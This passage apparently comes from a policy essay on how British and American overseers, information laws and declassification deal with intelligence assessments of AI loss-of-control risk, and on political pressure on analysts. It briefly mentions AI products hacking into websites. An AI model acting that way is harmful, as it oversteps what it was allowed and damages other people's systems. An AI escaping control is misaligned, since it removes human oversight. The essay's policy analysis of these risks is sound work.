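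The ISC has not yet published a finding on loss of control. Its annual report reproduces a summary of the agencies' threat assessment for April 2023 to March 2025, in which AI appears only as an aid to cyberattacks. The summary is weak evidence of the agencies' current views, because the period it covers ended more than six months before McCallum's first warning.

The committee has also been short of staff and money. In 2013 the government agreed that the committee should have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year, but by 2024/25 it had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million. Over roughly the same period, annual spending by the organisations the ISC oversees rose by £3 billion. The committee wrote that these problems and an outdated remit had at times left it unable to perform its legal duties. It also accused the Cabinet Office, which employs the committee's staff and contains bodies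 the committee oversees, of interfering in its work. The government has since promised more posts and a larger budget.

The ISC's remit covers MI5's new AI centre because MI5 is one of the seven organisations on the committee's official list. AISI is not on the list. If the centre's assessments depend on AISI's tests, the ISC can question MI5 about them but has no clear right to examine the institute. Other committees oversee the science department that runs AISI, but they aren't equipped to handle secret material routinely.

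Ordinary members of Parliament can ask ministers written questions, and in February 2026 one asked how the science department defines AI loss of control and whether other departments use the same definition. Narayan (2026), a junior minister, began his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, with the general point that many experts take the possibility seriously, and then turned to AISI's research. A shared definition would matter in an emergency, because departments that disagree about the term may also disagree about whether the emergency has begun.

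Inspectors general investigate waste, misconduct and poor performance in American agencies. They can read classified files, but they report mainly to agency heads and the congressional committees, and the public usually gets summaries. The DNI can stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the committees. The House bill would give that inspector general more law enforcement powers to pursue fraud and mismanagement. No inspector general is known to have published a finding on whether an agency is prepared for loss of control.

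Anyone may ask an American agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold properly classified material and may refuse even to confirm that a document exists. Britain's equivalent law does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and it lets other departments withhold information that came from those agencies. Requests about AI may therefore work better with a department that received a warning than with the agency that wrote it. A department's own records can reveal a lot, as the Medicare emails from Australia show.

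Declassification is the slowest route. American records are normally due for automatic release after 25 years, with exceptions for sensitive material, so an assessment written in 2026 might stay secret until 2051 or later. Governments can release assessments sooner. The White House released the main judgements of the Iraq estimate in July 2003, nine months after analysts finished it, when the failure to find the weapons had become a political problem.

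### Pressure on analysts

Political leaders can influence an assessment before anyone decides whether to publish it. In May 2025 Gabbard, then the DNI, dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the Tren de Aragua gang's operations in the United States. Trump had claimed that the government was directing them, to justify deporting alleged gang members under a wartime law of 1798.

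The public could read that assessment because a press freedom group obtained a redacted copy through an information request within a month of its date. About a week after its release, Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders. Her office said it was removing people who had politicised intelligence. The New York Times later reported emails in which her acting chief of staff had asked analysts to rewrite the assessment so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. The timing does not prove why Gabbard dismissed the two leaders, but other analysts could easily conclude that unwelcome findings might put their jobs at risk.

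Langan-Riekhof had earlier led the long-range group that wrote *Global Trends 2040*, which mentions runaway AI. The dismissal removed one of the few senior officials who had publicly worked on such long-term dangers, though nothing suggests that AI played any part in it.

Analysts can face pressure without orders or dismissals. The presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure reported in 2005 that it had found no case of politicians making analysts change their judgements. But it also described a working environment that did not encourage scepticism about the conventional view. An analyst who thinks loss of control is likely may face similar pressure under an administration that treats winning the AI race as the priority.

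Clayton's two posts, as DNI and White House AI czar, make secret assessments harder to judge from outside. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the DNI now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An analyst who writes that the administration's AI plan is failing would be criticising a plan the director helped make, and ODNI's analytic standards cannot remove the temptation to soften the assessment.

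So far Clayton has not dismissed the dangers. In an October interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he said companies were responsible if their AI products hacked into websites. His analysts might therefore feel free to describe such incidents frankly, but his emphasis on being first could make it harder for them to write that the whole race is too dangerous.

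Officials' fear of dismissal would make public silence even less informative. Suppose it raised the chance of silence from 0.80 to 0.93 where a serious assessment exists, and left it at 0.95 where none does. An outsider who initially put the chance of a serious assessment at 50 per cent would lower it only to 49 per cent after observing silence. A public warning that contradicted the president's policy would be much stronger evidence, because few officials would risk their jobs to give one without serious analysis to support it.
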